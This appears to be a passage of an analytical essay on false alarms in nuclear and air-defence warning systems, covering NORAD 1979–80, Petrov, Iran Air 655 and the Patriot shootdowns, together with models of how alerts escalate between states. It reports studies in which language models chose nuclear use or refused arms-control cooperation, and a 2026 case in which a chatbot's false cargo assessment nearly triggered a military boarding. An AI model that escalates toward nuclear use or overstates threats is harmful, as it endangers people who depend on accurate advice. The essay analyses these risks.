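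The models' aggression varied from one kind of decision to another. Claude was among the least forceful in the escalation scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini had the highest rate of choosing not to escalate and also the highest rate of choosing nuclear use. A developer could not assume that a model that was cautious in one kind of crisis would be cautious elsewhere.

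Neither study can show whether unequal error costs make a language model suspicious. The developers trained these models as general-purpose assistants, not as attack detectors with a heavy penalty for missed attacks, so the models' escalation cannot be attributed to such a penalty. Jensen and colleagues say they cannot explain why the models differ, because the companies do not disclose how they trained them. Their scenarios also have no correct answers, so nobody can use them to check whether a model overestimated a threat. To test whether the penalty for missing an attack causes suspicion, researchers would need to vary it, which Jensen and colleagues, Payne, and Betley and colleagues did not do.

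That experiment will have to account for unstable answers. All five runs of the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A researcher who asked each question once could easily mistake this inconsistency for a change in how the model assesses threats.

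## What past false alarms show about the cause

Nobody has published a comparison of real warning systems trained with different error penalties, so the closest evidence on what causes false alarms is the record of past false alarms. Weighted training cannot have caused those in older, hand-written systems, but they show which faults a different loss function could have fixed.

A false alarm can begin with a false input that makes screens show an event that never happened. It can also begin with a real but ambiguous signal that passes a low alarm threshold, or with people or software misinterpreting accurate data. Responding to an alarm has a separate threshold. Unequal error costs directly affect where people set both thresholds, but not whether a computer chip fails and creates a false input.

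### The routine alarms

In June 1980, after two false alerts in four days, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), includes official counts of missile display conferences, in which duty officers at four command posts compared their data.

| Period | Routine conferences | Conferences on a possible threat to North America |
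|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |

Officers therefore considered a possible threat to North America about twice a week. Only four alarms in those 18 months reached the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers and began measures to protect the forces. The highest level, a missile attack conference, would have included the President, and nobody had ever called one.

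The clearest support for blaming a low threshold is Hart and Goldwater's explanation that the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss any launch. Planners chose sensitive detection, so a great many harmless events needed checking. But officers also held routine conferences when someone moved or reconfigured a sensor, so not every conference in the count was a false alarm. Because a conference did very little harm, the threshold for calling one should be low under the cost rule.

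Real objects caused two of the four more serious alarms. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and generated a false report of a launch and an impact. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands for troop training, and one seemed as if it might hit the United States. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, said that such errors could happen again because no system can cover every exception. A stricter rule for projecting an impact point might have prevented both alarms, but it would have delayed the warning of a real attack.

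The other two alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980, had nothing to do with ambiguous signals.

### Simulated missiles and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that operators could not dismiss the warning as a local glitch because it matched the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos, and appeared at four command centres at once.

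The attack looked realistic because it was a simulation. NORAD was testing software on the computers that processed live warnings, and the simulated attack appeared on the live display. Bomber crews went to their aircraft, and at least ten fighters took off. The airborne command post from which the President would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the President on board. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, so officers who checked them could tell that the attack was not real.

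Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote to the head of the Air Force that four months of tests had not reproduced the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD then opened a separate $16 million test centre so that nobody would need to run simulations on the live system.

No choice of loss function would have prevented this alarm. A good classifier that receives a realistic simulation of 1,400 missiles should report an attack. If a model trained with R = 99 scored that input 0.9999, the same model trained without the weight would still score it 0.99.

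The alerts of June 1980 began with a cheap, faulty chip. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch because its display received the data by a different route. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board and start their engines.

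Officers at every command post realised within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, and the numbers followed no sensible sequence and differed from post to post. Even so, the alert lasted 32 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered other precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that no attack was under way.

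Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. A software change meant to catch the false messages failed, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo that SAC took precautions such as sending bomber crews to their aircraft even when it knew the warning data were ambiguous (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980). A faulty chip produced the false data, but the crews boarded because SAC had set a low threshold for responding. Hart and Goldwater defended that threshold as prudent because bombers would have only a few minutes to escape a real attack, and starting their engines would not commit anyone to war.

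After the false alarms of June 3 and 6, 1980, Strategic Air Command raised its threshold for alerting the bomber force. Previously, a duty officer had to alert the force on any indication of an attack. Under the new rule, the officer in most conditions first had to compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors. That check would probably have kept the bombers' engines off on both days, and it required no change to the detectors.

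Sources disagree on the date of one of the best-known stories about these alarms. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told by phone in the middle of the night that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. He was about to wake the President when he was told in another call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because the November screens showed 1,400 missiles, while the faulty chip behind the June alarm turned zeros into twos and could easily have produced 2,200.

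### Sunlight on clouds and a research rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, an engineer and the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

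Petrov knew that the system had been in service for only about a year and still had faults. He had also learned to expect an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. Crew members watching the satellite images could not see any exhaust plumes. Ground radars could not yet show whether missiles were coming. He reported a false alarm, and some minutes later the radars confirmed that there was no attack.

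Soviet investigators found that the satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. The designers had tried to avoid such reflections by having the satellites view the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would appear against black space. That night the Sun, the clouds and the satellite happened to line up.

The infrared signal was real, but the computer's rules did not allow for clouds that could look like five launches. A higher threshold probably would not have prevented the alarm, because the computer gave the supposed launches its top rating. A similar error occurred in 1960, when echoes from the Moon caused an American radar in Greenland to report a missile attack. A machine-learning model trained without examples of such reflections could fail in the same way, whatever its loss function.

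Petrov later told interviewers that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. If that was his estimate, he used a far higher threshold than a warning officer normally should. A 50 per cent chance of a nuclear attack is more than enough reason to alert a superior, unless the officer fears that the superior will respond by launching missiles. That fear was reasonable, because Soviet leaders were afraid of a surprise attack that autumn.

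The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) states that only Petrov's doubt prevented a Soviet launch, which is hard to establish because nobody knows what the people above him would have done. His doubt removed one dangerous step from the process, but he had no authority to fire anything. The generals and political leaders who did would have had several more minutes in which the radars showed nothing.

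On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like an American missile fired from a submarine. Petrov had thought five missiles were too few for an attack, but these operators could see one as plausible, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia might blind its radars before a larger strike.

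The radar measurements were accurate. Norway had told the Russian government about the rocket launch weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Within minutes, operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects Russia's leader to the military command, for the first time.

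Analysts disagree about how dangerous this was, and Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, had political reasons to dramatise it. Either way, the missing notice explains the alarm better than the threshold does. Without notice, a large rocket rising near Russia's northern coast deserved attention. Advance notice would have made the same radar track routine, because it lowers the probability that a launch is an attack.

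### Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns

None of these nuclear alarms led to a launch, but some false alarms in air defence have killed people.

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack. They warned it by radio and got no reply, then fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

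The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found from the recorded data that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and that they had received a military code. The investigators thought an operator might have picked up the military code from a military aircraft still at the airport. They also concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data.

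Bad displays may have contributed. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from small numerical displays and work out whether it was rising. Some later analysts also think that the system reassigned the airliner's first track number to another aircraft, which was descending, and that this confused the captain. If so, the system made correct data easy to misread.

Fear of missing an attack was also part of the background. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The Stark did not fire a shot, and its captain lost his command. The Navy then reminded captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. A captain who had seen what happened to the Stark had good reason to accept weaker evidence of a threat.

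A low threshold for action and an inflated estimate of the threat could both have contributed to the decision to fire, and the two explanations are difficult to separate. Even with a low threshold, the crew might not have fired at a climbing airliner if they had believed the data on their own consoles. But people who expect an attack may read ambiguous reports as confirmation of one.

The Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 Iraq war provide better evidence for the threshold explanation. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado bomber returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew therefore thought it was aimed at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

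Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the computer's criteria for this kind of missile were too broad. The developers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification equipment had also probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications to get a wider picture of the air traffic. Broad criteria act as a low threshold because the system needs less evidence to call an object a missile. A heavy training weight on missed missiles would tend to have the same effect.

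On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without realising that the battery was in automatic mode, and it fired. The false track began the incident, but automatic mode let the battery fire without a further human decision, when someone might have asked for more evidence.

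The low base rate of missile attacks made both errors more likely. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions during the main fighting, while Iraq had launched only nine ballistic missile attacks against areas that Patriots defended. The designers had prepared the system for heavy missile attacks, in which slow human decisions could be fatal. In Iraq, for each chance to intercept a missile, it had thousands of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so a threshold suited to heavy attacks was too low.

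### The Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the incident in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), citing four people familiar with it. One of them called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

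Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence from a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated around the military.

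Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. According to the Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

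The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Intelligence officers judge a report partly by its source, and the standard format could have made an unchecked chatbot answer look as if an analyst had weighed several sources to write it. The officers also had no equivalent of NORAD's blank sensors, because no instrument could show from a distance that the ship's containers held no weapons parts.

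This case is recent and involves AI, but it is weak evidence about unequal error costs. Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot or described its training, and it is unknown whether it gave a probability or simply named the cargo. A chatbot that wasn't biased towards threats would also make some mistakes of this kind. To find out whether this one was biased, investigators would need to know how often it had mistaken weapons parts for ordinary goods, and those errors would probably not have come to light.

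The account also relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to have full access to examine the case. It adds that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

### Which alarms a low threshold explains

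Sorting the incidents by cause requires some guesswork, particularly about what would have happened with a different threshold.

| Alarm | Main fault | Would a higher alarm threshold have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many routine American conferences, 1979–80 | Harmless events that resembled launches | Yes, but it might also have missed launches |
| Rocket body and Soviet training launch, 1979–80 | Real objects with misleading paths | Possibly |
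| NORAD, November 1979 | Simulated attack on live screens | No |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Faulty chip | No, but a stricter response rule could have kept the bombers' engines off |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Sunlight that the software rated as certain launches | Probably not |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Crew misread accurate data | Possibly |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Advance notice did not reach radar crews | Probably not |
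| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Criteria for missiles were too broad | Probably |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track and automatic firing | Unclear |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Chatbot misidentified cargo | Unknown |

Low thresholds probably cause most false alarms, but few of the famous nuclear ones. This seriously weakens the argument that unequal error costs are the main danger. Even if developers weighted both kinds of error equally, a simulated attack could still appear on live warning screens, as at NORAD in 1979, and advance notice of a rocket launch could still fail to reach a radar crew, as in Russia in 1995.

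The argument is stronger for air defence. A Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003 because the system needed too little evidence to classify an object as a missile. The 1987 attack on the USS Stark, which was hit by two missiles without firing in its own defence, shows why designers might have wanted a low threshold. A low threshold can also make other faults worse. In 1980, a faulty chip generated false warnings, and Strategic Air Command crews started the engines of their nuclear bombers only because the rule required a response to any indication of attack.

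Famous nuclear cases are also likely to understate the role of thresholds. With R = 1,000, the invented warning system raised about 8,100 false alarms in ten million events. Two independent sensors with that false-alarm rate would both raise a false alarm for the same event only about seven times. Requiring the sensors to agree therefore removes nearly all alarms caused by ordinary noise, but it does not stop a false message that enters the system after the sensors, as in 1979 and 1980, until someone checks the sensors. The alarms that reached senior officials are thus those this protection was least able to stop, and a country with only one kind of sensor could have a very different record.

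The checks also depended on good timing. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive discusses, argues that the American alerts could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The sensors showed no launches on 3 June 1980, but less than three months earlier they had detected four real missiles from the Kuril Islands. If the chip had failed on the day of those launches, officers would have seen real launches on one screen and false ones on another.

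The surviving record is also incomplete. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that equipment faults sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of them before June 1980. The public did not learn of an alert on 28 May 1980, when SAC received false indications of missiles for six seconds, until Brown's memo came out decades later. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence". GAO (1985) told Congress that false events had continued despite later fixes.

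Far less is public about other nuclear powers' false alarms than about American ones. Petrov's story came out only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and China has published no comparable account. The American cases are better documented partly because Congress investigated them. The investigators were looking for broken equipment and bad management. They counted conferences and tested chips but did not publish the thresholds at which satellites reported a launch, so an outsider cannot calculate how many of the 147 possible threats a different threshold would have removed.

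## How false alarms escalate between states that fear attack

The American alerts of 1979 and 1980 ended within the hour, and there is no public record of Soviet forces going on alert in response. Critics of unequal error costs fear a worse sequence, in which a false alarm leads one country to take precautions, its rival mistakes them for preparations to attack, and each then reacts to the other. Political scientists explained decades ago why this could happen, but how often it happens is much less certain.

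### The security dilemma

The idea goes back to the political scientist John Herz. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), he argued that when groups live side by side without a higher authority to protect them, each has to worry about attack and so tries to become more powerful. This makes its neighbours less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn, even if nobody wants a war.

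*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explained that states usually can't protect themselves without frightening other states, whereas a householder can put bars on the windows without frightening anyone except burglars. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut Germany off from its colonies and trade, whatever the British intended.

The dilemma is worst for countries that a sudden attack could destroy. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and might have been in grave danger by then, so it tried to intervene early. In detection terms, a vulnerable country has good reason to set a high cost ratio, R, and act on weak evidence. If its rival is equally vulnerable, both will react quickly to each other.

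Jervis believed that leaders made this escalation worse when they assumed their peaceful intentions were obvious to the other side. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that the NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression. He added that any country that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody is chasing them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of Soviet aggression.

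### When too little alarm is the danger

Jervis called this kind of escalation a spiral. In the spiral model, one state threatens another, hoping to make it behave better, but the threat frightens or angers the other state into behaving worse. The first state concludes that it was too lenient and makes another threat. The remedy is to reassure the other side.

The deterrence model implies the opposite policy, because it holds that too little alarm leads to war. In this model, a state makes concessions to keep the peace, and an aggressor takes them as a sign of weakness and demands more. When the state finally decides to resist, the aggressor doesn't believe it and keeps pressing until war starts.

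Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, noted that states have gone to war both after overestimating an opponent's hostility and after underestimating it. The appeasers of the 1930s completely misread Hitler, and Britain and France would have done better to fight earlier. Historians still disagree about whether Britain judged German intentions correctly before 1914.

Whether the spiral model or the deterrence model applies depends largely on the opponent. According to *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT course handout, threats are safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because it is only testing whether others have noticed its aggression. Radar can't measure how an opponent sees itself, and a developer deciding how heavily to penalize missed attacks can't know which kind of opponent the system will face in twenty years.

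But the deterrence model mainly concerns how to answer demands over months or years. A government can refuse concessions and keep strong forces while requiring good evidence before it sends bombers into the air. The model therefore supports firmness more than it supports a low alarm threshold, although a visible alert might sometimes make an aggressor hesitate.

Accurate warning would not end every spiral either. Another set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguishes conflicts driven by misperception from those driven by competition for security. Better software could help with misperception, but two countries that understood each other perfectly might still arm against each other, because each could become a real threat later.

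### From one false alarm to a chain of alerts

Suppose country A's warning system reports an attack that is not happening. A sends crews to their bombers while officers check the data. Country B's satellites and listening posts pick up the activity, and B's analysts judge it more likely that A is about to attack. B puts its own forces on alert. A then detects B's alert, which seems to confirm the original false alarm. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes this sequence.

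In the last step, A's officials mistake B's reaction to their own alert for independent evidence of an attack, and the resulting error can be large. Suppose they put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 before learning of B's alert. They assume that B would certainly go on alert before attacking, but that a peaceful B would do so only 1 per cent of the time. The news therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 100, and their estimate rises to about 9 per cent. But if A's own alert had a 90 per cent chance of provoking even a peaceful B, the news should multiply the odds by only 1.1, and the estimate should stay at about 0.1 per cent.

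A simple model gives an idea of how long such chains could last. Suppose each alert provokes another with probability r. The false alarm produces one alert, which produces a second with probability r, a third with probability r², and so on. The average total is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + ... = 1/(1 − r)

| Chance that an alert provokes another (r) | Average number of alerts | Chance of ten or more alerts |
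|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 in a billion |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 39% |

The total rises steeply when r is high. Reducing r from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the average number of alerts, as would eliminating half of all false alarms.

The chain stays short if even one country rarely responds to the other's alerts. If B answers 90 per cent of A's alerts with its own but A answers only 10 per cent of B's, a false alarm in A produces about two alerts on average, including the first, compared with ten if both countries answered 90 per cent.

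These chains also change the true cost ratio. Suppose planners set R at 1,000 by comparing the harm from a missed attack with the harm from a single unnecessary alert. If r is 0.9 and every alert does the same harm, a false alarm does ten times as much harm as they assumed, so R should be 100. For the invented detector with a d-prime of 4, lowering R to 100 cuts false alarms by almost nine-tenths but roughly doubles missed attacks.

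Even this leaves out the risk that an alert leads to war. If each alert had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war as bad as a missed attack, a chain of ten would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. R could then never exceed 1,000, however much planners feared missing an attack.

### How a crisis makes alarms more frequent

In a crisis, officials have reason to think an attack is more likely. With R at 1,000, raising the assumed base rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 increases the same detector's false-alarm rate from about 0.08 per cent to 2.3 per cent. At the Space Force's rate of 6,500 events a month, the detector would produce about 150 false alarms a month instead of five.

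This is the right adjustment if attacks have become 100 times as likely. The system would catch 98 attacks in 100, and about 4 per cent of its alarms would be real. But if the tension came from an earlier false alarm and the true base rate hadn't changed, only about 0.04 per cent of the alarms would be real. Officials would overestimate the chance that each alarm was real by a factor of about 100.

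The two effects multiply. If the crisis also raised r from 0.5 to 0.9 and the same share of alarms still led to alerts, there would be about 140 times as many alerts as before.

Cold War procedures seem to have included a cruder version of this adjustment. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning reports on whether an attack was likely. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis, intelligence would already be positive, so a false alarm from a single sensor could be enough to produce that warning.

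That would remove the protection of requiring two physically different sensors to agree. Blair also wrote that NORAD worried about sabotage and was prepared, in a nuclear crisis, to count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. A broken radar could then have had the same effect as one that detected missiles.

### What the chain model leaves out

In the model, every alert is equally serious and r stays constant. In a real crisis, each alert might be larger than the last and more likely to provoke another. The chain could also end quickly if leaders telephone each other or learn that the first alarm was false. The model also omits time, but the American alert of 3 June 1980 lasted only 32 minutes and could have ended before Soviet leaders had decided how to respond.

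Acemoglu (2023) describes formal models of the security dilemma in which states gradually learn what kind of opponent they face. These models can produce spirals, but also traps in which conflict persists and cycles in which it comes and goes. A country that had seen several of its rival's alerts end harmlessly might become less likely to respond to the next one, but it might also ignore a real one.

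Nobody has measured r, and the few cases on record suggest that it varies widely. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American and Soviet forces were on alert for almost the same 30 days, according to Barrett and colleagues. In October 1973 the United States raised its alert level to discourage Soviet intervention in the Middle East. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's discussions, later wrote that its members considered responding with an alert of their own and decided not to. The three American bomber alerts of 1979 and 1980 apparently provoked no Soviet alert, but three cases are too few to show that r was low. Even if r had been 0.6, there would have been about a 6 per cent chance that none of the three provoked a response.

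### RYaN and Able Archer

The closest historical test is the Soviet war scare of the early 1980s. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for a nuclear first strike. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a joint programme to look for signs of preparation, called RYaN after the Russian initials for nuclear missile attack. KGB officers in London had to watch for lights burning late at the Ministry of Defence and for rises in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were unpaid.

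Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, said that he and his colleagues mostly didn't believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs anyway because headquarters in Moscow had asked for them, and the reports alarmed headquarters further. Unequal error costs can mislead an organisation in this way even when its members have fairly accurate beliefs. An officer risked more by omitting a sign than by including it, so officers had a low threshold for reporting, but headquarters read their reports as evidence of how likely an attack was.

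RYaN also included a computer model, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described in a 1990 report declassified in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted factors into a score for Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet leaders thought they would be safe at 60 per cent or more, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The model measured a weakness that they feared would tempt the United States to attack, but it did not detect attacks.

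Barrett warns in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that an exercise can trigger an inadvertent war if another country misreads it. The usual example is NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for requesting and ordering the use of nuclear weapons. During the exercise, KGB headquarters wrongly told its stations in Western Europe that American bases had gone on alert. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness, and some prepared to use nuclear weapons.

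American intelligence noticed part of this. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised his commander not to raise the American alert level in response, and the escalation stopped there. The advisory board concluded that the officers had made the right choice by instinct, since nobody had told them how worried Soviet leaders might be.

Accounts differ on how close this came to war. Hot Air's *Could U.S.-Russia tensions go nuclear?* (2015) puts Soviet leaders "on the brink" of a pre-emptive nuclear attack. The advisory board more cautiously thought that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger without realising it. American intelligence agencies had concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles agreed in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws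 on archives from former Warsaw Pact countries. Miles found that their officers observed the exercise calmly and that RYaN was far from operational at the time.

The air alert is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't prove that anyone in Moscow expected an attack. American bomber crews started their engines in June 1980 on data that their commanders already doubted, and the Soviet alert may have been a similar precaution. If so, Able Archer supports the first half of the feared sequence, in which one side's harmless activity leads the other to raise its readiness, but not the second half, because Perroots and his commander did not respond.

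### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the American warning and launch sequence using NORAD's figures on false alarms. They concluded that in a lengthy crisis there was about a 50 per cent chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack. This estimate assumes that both superpowers would have adopted launch on warning, which the researchers thought likely in a serious crisis. It applies only once a crisis has begun, so it does not measure the yearly risk.

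A central question in such models is whether officers can identify a false alarm before leaders run out of time. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed follows an exponential distribution, so if the average is y minutes and leaders have w minutes, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is e^(−w/y). Their highest yearly figure for American conferences on a possible threat is 255, a rate of about 21 in a 30-day crisis. If officers took an average of one minute to resolve each alarm, a figure invented for illustration, and leaders had five minutes, the chance that at least one alarm in the crisis would outlast the deadline would be 13 per cent. If leaders had only two minutes, it would be 94 per cent.

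Barrett and colleagues also estimated that the United States and Russia would most likely have one crisis every 50 years, and at most three, and assumed that each would last 13 to 30 days. They used false-alarm figures from 1977 to 1983 because NORAD has not released newer ones, and assumed that Russian warning systems work much like American ones. A computer then drew 10,000 combinations of values from the ranges they considered plausible.

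| | Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | Leaders would believe one only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly chance of a launch on a false alarm | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

Under these assumptions, the two countries are in crisis only about 0.16 per cent of the time, or 14 hours in an average year. Yet about half of the risk in the first column comes from those hours.

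Barrett and colleagues' weakest estimate is the chance that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm. They knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider launching, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and Yeltsin did not launch. Their statistical method starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After a single case with no launch, it gives an average chance of one in three that the next leader would launch, which mostly reflects how little anyone knows. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values.

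The record can't settle the matter. The researchers calculated that 37 years without such a war would be evidence against an average yearly risk above 8 per cent. But if the yearly risk were 2 per cent, there would still be a 47 per cent chance of getting through those years without one.

Both models also omit the spiral that critics of threat-biased AI fear most, in which one false alarm helps to cause a crisis and makes the next false alarm more likely. Barrett and colleagues assume that false alarms do not affect the chance of a crisis and that they happen independently of each other. Including the spiral would raise the estimates, but it is unclear by how much.

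If the yearly risk of a launch stays at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one launch in a century is 63 per cent. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (2026) argues for reducing the chance of nuclear use now while working to abolish the weapons. He is concerned that AI deceptions and human self-deception could otherwise make nuclear war inevitable. "Inevitable" is too strong for these models, because governments can change the yearly risk.

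### What military AI could add

AI could affect these chains even if no country used it to control nuclear weapons. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 SIPRI study by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, examines conventional weapons that find targets with little human help, as well as software that advises commanders. Software that speeds up decisions leaves less time to discover that an alarm was false. It could also let B respond to A's alert before A has cancelled it.

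Chernavskikh and Palayer expect software to be better at predicting where a missile will land than at working out what a government intends. B's analysts have to judge intent to explain why A's bombers are on alert. A model trained to avoid missing attacks might give too much weight to the hostile explanation, which would raise r.

Conventional attacks can also damage the warning system. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. If Russia treated the loss of a sensor in a crisis as a sign of nuclear attack, as NORAD did in Blair's account, a strike on a radar could raise an alarm and remove one means of checking it.

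The study does not estimate the size of these effects, but it gives reasons to think they will differ between countries. Russia and the United States are the most exposed because they can launch within minutes. Large, varied arsenals will probably survive an AI-assisted attack in the near term, which gives their owners less reason to panic, while smaller forces such as Pakistan's or North Korea's may become more vulnerable.

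Smaller wars could provide the crises in which false alarms escalate. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the superpowers kept their proxy wars from becoming direct ones partly because they could talk to each other and had hours to decide. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to increase the pressure to escalate and weaken some of those restraints, though they note that it could also help manage crises.

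### Whether better detection would calm a crisis

Better warning could make both countries less afraid of attack. Jervis argued that inspection eases the security dilemma, because a country that expects to see an attack coming can wait before it reacts. An accurate missile detector would let a country wait for the same reason.

With the crisis base rate of 1 in 1,000 and R still at 1,000, combining two independent sensors raises d-prime from 4 to about 5.7. The combined system would catch 99.8 per cent of attacks, and its false-alarm rate would be 0.23 per cent, down from 2.3 per cent for a single sensor. That rate is still about three times the single sensor's rate in peacetime. D-prime would have to reach about 6.3 to bring false alarms back to the peacetime rate.

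A sensitive detector can also reassure its operators when it gives no alarm, because it rarely misses an attack. Silence from a detector that catches 80 per cent of attacks divides the odds of an attack by about five, while silence from one that catches 99.8 per cent divides them by more than 400. This is an argument for a fairly low alarm threshold as well as for better sensors.

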